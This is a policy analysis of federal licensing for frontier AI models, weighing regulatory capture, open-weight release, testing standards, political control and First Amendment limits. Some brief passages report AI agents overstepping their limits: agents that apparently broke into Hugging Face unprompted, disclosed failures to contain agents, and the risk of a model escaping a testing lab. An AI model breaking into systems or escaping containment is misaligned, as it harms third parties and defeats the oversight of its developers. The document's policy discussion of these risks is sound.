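The companies now ask for less regulation than they once did. When the government limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Altman announced it as "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI still wants federal rules and had published a blueprint for them earlier that month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to stop unsafe models, rather than a licensing requirement.

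### Protection for the companies already ahead

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Lyons (2026) accepts that Altman's concern about safety was sincere but argues that established companies can afford compliance costs that would keep startups out. A license can also make products more alike, because every company must meet the same requirements.

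The drug industry shows how high a barrier licensing can create. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a study of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, cites research that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Most of that pays for developing and testing the drug, so it is not the cost of the license alone. Still, only a wealthy company can afford to produce the evidence the regulator requires.

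The cost of training is already a barrier to entry in frontier AI. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If a license application cost $5 million, it would add less than 4 percent. But if each day of waiting cost the company $1 million, a 90-day review would cost $90 million, almost two-thirds as much as the training run. An established company can keep selling its previous model during the review, while a startup may have nothing else to sell. A short deadline for the review would therefore help new competitors much more than a discount on the fee. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

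Congress could instead require licenses only from big companies. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this in July 2023. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would have licensed "dominant" platforms, including some that offer generative AI, based on their sales and number of users. It would have exempted startups, but also any small company with a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

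Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, would be hard to prevent because most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, or hope to. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they take industry jobs, rotating their roles and consulting independent experts. These measures would help, but strict limits on later employment would make it harder for the agency to recruit the specialists it needs.

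In a 2023 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that concentration creates a safety problem, because a single flaw can affect thousands of products if they all depend on a few licensed models. Licensing might make each model safer but its failure more damaging.

### Whether an open-weight model could pass

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies and officials with access to the best models. He wanted the law to regulate how people use AI and leave its development open. Guha and colleagues cite the essay to show that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws in software. If fewer people can examine a model, some of its faults may go unnoticed for longer.

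Open-weight developers also couldn't meet some common license conditions. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, force them to install a fix, or withdraw the model after an accident.

A regulator could meet part of this objection by testing an open-weight model without its safeguards and approving it if it lacked the dangerous ability. Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier sections, would fail this test because its model, without safeguards, raised novices' success at planning a biological weapon by 25 points, above the company's limit of 10. Better filters might make the model fit for release as a chatbot, but not with open weights.

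Licensing would limit how capable an open-weight model could be in a few dangerous fields. At first, it would not affect developers below the compute threshold, including most academics. It would affect them more as training got cheaper, unless Congress or the agency raised the threshold.

### Too few experts, and no agreed test

Car regulators can design crash tests because they know how people use cars. Guha and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no comparable standard task, so a regulator would struggle to set a passing score that made sense for every use. Lyons thinks the government could offer only "a false sense of security", since even developers cannot predict all their models' failures.

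*Certified Safe* tries to solve this by borrowing from aircraft certification. While the model is training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for it and the developer plans an experiment to check each one. The developer then runs these experiments on the finished model. Tamarack would at least know the rules before its results came in. But Salvador accepts that writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments are among the plan's biggest unsolved problems.

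A narrow license, covering only specific dangers, would be more realistic than one certifying that a model is safe for every purpose. Officials could refuse to license a model that helps novices make nerve agents without assessing all its other uses. They would have to make clear that approval covers only those dangers, because a hospital or bank may trust a government license more than a company's own report.

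Approval can also weaken lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker. If Congress wanted licensed developers to remain open to such lawsuits, it would need to write that into the statute.

Critics are right that reviews can be slow. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) puts safety reviews of new aircraft at five to nine years, longer than the time since ChatGPT's release. But agencies can get faster. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for standard drug applications was 10.1 months in 2018, compared with 2.8 years for standard and priority applications combined between 1986 and 1992. Congress helped in 1992 by letting the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers.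 Researchers also found that the agency was accepting less evidence, so some of the speed may have come from reduced scrutiny.

The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, though most do one job, which makes them much easier to test than a frontier model. The agency has begun to let makers of such devices describe future updates in their original application. If it approves the plan, they can make limited changes without applying again, but they can't extend the device to a new group of patients. Tamarack might similarly get advance permission to strengthen its filters but have to reapply before giving the model control of laboratory equipment.

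### Regulating the model or what people do with it

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email can be marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They wanted more of the defense to happen outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraud.

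Guha and colleagues make a similar argument about biological weapons. In 2010, after scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome, people feared that amateurs would make pathogens at home, but the fear proved exaggerated. Guha and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's information about possible pandemics with Wikipedia's and found the two substantially similar. Controls on laboratories and suppliers might therefore prevent more harm than controls on models.

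That comparison was reasonable for the models of the time, but by September 2026 Anthropic thought its newest model could probably help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Controls on laboratories are still worthwhile, and a country can adopt them alongside licensing. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

Harm can also occur without a malicious user. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. A law about harmful uses would hardly cover such a case, but a license condition on how the developer runs its tests might have prevented it.

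### Developers outside the United States

A licensing requirement would apply to foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, much as FDA approval requirements apply to imported drugs. It would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model weights, because Americans could still download them. An attacker abroad could use an unlicensed model against an American hospital without breaking any licensing rule that the United States could enforce. Guha and colleagues think evasion would be especially common for AI, because governments already struggle to control software exports.

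The benefit of refusing a license therefore depends on how soon someone else offers the same ability. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable open-weight model six months after regulators refuse Tamarack a license, Americans have gained six months. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen unless work is already well advanced. Security conditions could lengthen this delay by making American models harder to steal.

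Refusing American licenses would mostly move customers abroad if foreign open-weight models caught up within a few weeks, but the foreign competition argument against licensing would be weak if they took two years.

### What events since 2023 have changed

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wanted to require licenses only for AI that posed a real chance of large-scale harm and that other kinds of regulation could not handle.

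The evidence of danger is now much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. These incidents did not cause a catastrophe, but they make it hard to dismiss loss of control as purely theoretical.

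However, not all of them support the usual form of license, which is a license to deploy. It would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, and Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks barriers to release could make matters worse. In remarks carried by Encode, an AI policy group, she argued that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Delaying a release gives a company more time with a model that outside experts cannot examine.

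The UK institute's disclosure also raises a problem for supporters of government testing. A government laboratory required to test every frontier model would be another place from which a model might escape. A licensing law would need security rules for the testers as well as the developers.

There is less evidence on whether other regulation has failed. GPT-5.3-Codex stayed on sale throughout the public argument over its safeguards, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products while the government was delaying their release. These cases are stronger evidence that the power to delay a release changes developers' behavior than that it prevents harm.

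Lyons draws a different lesson from Mythos. Anthropic found the danger through its own tests, withheld the model and gave a small group of companies access so they could improve their defenses, though no law required it to. The episode shows that a developer can act responsibly when its reputation is at stake, but a licensing law is meant for developers that would not act responsibly in that position.

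### The danger of political control

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials may use a license to reward friends and punish critics. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, warns that this danger is unusually high for AI because people use it to write, argue and make images. A president who can delay a model can pressure its developer to change the model's answers about politics.

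Delay could hurt a company even if the agency never refuses a license. Suppose an agency approves one developer's model in 20 days but asks a rival that has criticized the president for more documents on day 85 of a 90-day review. The request may look reasonable, so the rival may have trouble proving retaliation while it loses customers to the approved developer.

China is usually cited as a warning that registration can turn into licensing. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement for products already in use, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". Although American courts would be a much stronger obstacle to such a change, the example shows why a registration law should state plainly that officials cannot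 reject a complete form.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress has similar worries. It notes that President Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI" and thinks the administration could secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of its release.

Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the administration's informal 2026 system is worse in some ways, because an agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Londoño wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and clearly constrains officials.

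This is the strongest argument against giving an agency broad discretion. It is much weaker against a rule such as "no release if the upper estimate of added success exceeds 10 points", because a court could check whether the agency had applied the rule. Regulators are furthest from agreeing on a numerical rule for loss of control, where they would have to rely most on judgment.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

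The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to explain that clients might still owe court costs. A state can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

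In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the government's power to require disclosures. California had required certain pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost abortions available from the state. The Court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that abortion was a controversial topic.

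Two later decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to AI reporting. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court sided with the social network X against a requirement to report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In both cases, the court objected that the state was making companies express views on contested kinds of speech. The child-safety assessments were for officials rather than the public, so keeping a filing confidential does not guarantee that the requirement would survive a similar challenge.

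AVolunteer test result, such as 46 of 200 passing, and a meter reading, such as 117 gigawatt-hours, are facts about the developer's own product. A statement that "the catastrophic risk is acceptable" is closer to an opinion, and a developer could cite the Ninth Circuit's decisions to challenge a law that required it. The government would answer that help with nerve agents is not a contested political subject like hate speech. That argument is probably strong enough to defend disclosure of biological and chemical tests, but it is less certain to defend a requirement to discuss a model's effects on elections or public debate.

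A challenge to California's climate disclosure laws suggests that courts may be more willing to block requirements to disclose opinions than requirements to disclose measurements. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law that required companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but not a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The order was interim, so it is weak evidence of how judges would treat an AI law. Still, a cautious drafter would ask for measurements first and opinions only where necessary.

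### Licenses as prior restraint

A rule that requires permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

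The most similar dispute over software began in the 1990s, when export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A federal trial court treated the program's source code as speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the case never produced binding appellate precedent.

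Other courts have protected code while allowing the government to regulate what it does. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be expressive but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law behind it targeted the program's function.

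Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous AI, think training algorithms are probably protected speech but weights probably are not, because engineers read and discuss algorithms, while weights are billions of numbers that serve as instructions for a machine. They expect courts to protect at least some model outputs as the speech of the people who use the model. A developer that publishes weights could reply that the weights let other people speak and do research, and no court has settled the point.

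If courts did treat a license as a restraint on speech, the details of the law would matter. Drawing on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, and later decisions, Mark and Scher list four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify refusal.

S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, has most of these safeguards but no special route to a court. The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer, which makes it a stronger safety law but possibly easier to challenge. Courts may not require all these safeguards for rules unrelated to what a model expresses. A requirement to protect weights from theft would probably count as unrelated, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen might not.

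Courts can uphold even a rule that restricts speech based on its content if the rule is narrow and serves a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving disputes, without proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would help defend a law against models that assist with biological weapons, but they expect some judges to find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

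No court has yet ruled on a federal license for frontier models, so the last column of the table is a judgment about the likely risk.

| Duty | Closest cases | How safe it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the company's name and owners | *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which upheld registration for a seller of trading software | Safe |
| Reporting metered electricity or test scores | *Zauderer* | Fairly safe |
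| Publishing an opinion about catastrophic risk | *NIFLA*, *NetChoice*, *X Corp.* | Open to challenge |
| Holding a license to train a model | None close | Untested, but running computers looks more like conduct than speech |
| Holding a license to offer a model as a service | *Freedman*, *Corley* | Untested |
| Holding a license to publish weights | *Bernstein*, *Junger* | Untested, with the highest risk |
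| Changing a model's political answers to get a license | Cases against viewpoint discrimination | Very likely unconstitutional |

Mark and Scher also warn that an agency would take a legal risk by basing a licensing system on an old statute. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic or political importance.

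### Designs between disclosure and a full license

Congress could choose an option between a reporting law and a license for every frontier release. Each option addresses some objections well and others badly.

| Design | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fast approval for plainly harmless models | Licensing burdens ordinary products | Someone has to decide which models are harmless |
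| A waiting period that ends automatically | Officials can stall a company indefinitely | A short-staffed agency may miss a danger |
| Temporary power to block a model, with court review | Every developer has to wait for permission | Officials may learn of the danger too late |
| Licensed private assessors | The government lacks expert staff | Assessors may depend on the companies they judge |
| A license for training and internal use | Barriers to release ignore risks inside the company | Nobody can test a model before it exists |
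| Release to a growing number of users | There is no agreed test in advance | Nobody can limit an open-weight release this way |

Guha and colleagues suggest trying a "regulatory sandbox" before Congress creates a license. Companies would test new products under a regulator's supervision, and both sides would learn what a sensible test looks like. This would address the lack of standards without keeping every model off the market. But the companies most willing to take part may be those that least need supervision.

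A temporary power to block a model has some support from both left and right. The Center for American Progress has proposed one. Cato wants a narrow statute with firm limits on officials, which could fit the same design. However, Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, also insists that a federal law must replace the states' rules, which many Democrats would resist.

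The incoming Democratic majorities may prefer something stronger, but Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a possible veto from a president who favors light regulation. The Trump administration has already blocked one company's models and delayed another's, so it would find it hard to object in principle to a power to block or delay models. It would have more reason to object to the deadlines, published reasons and court review that would come with that power.
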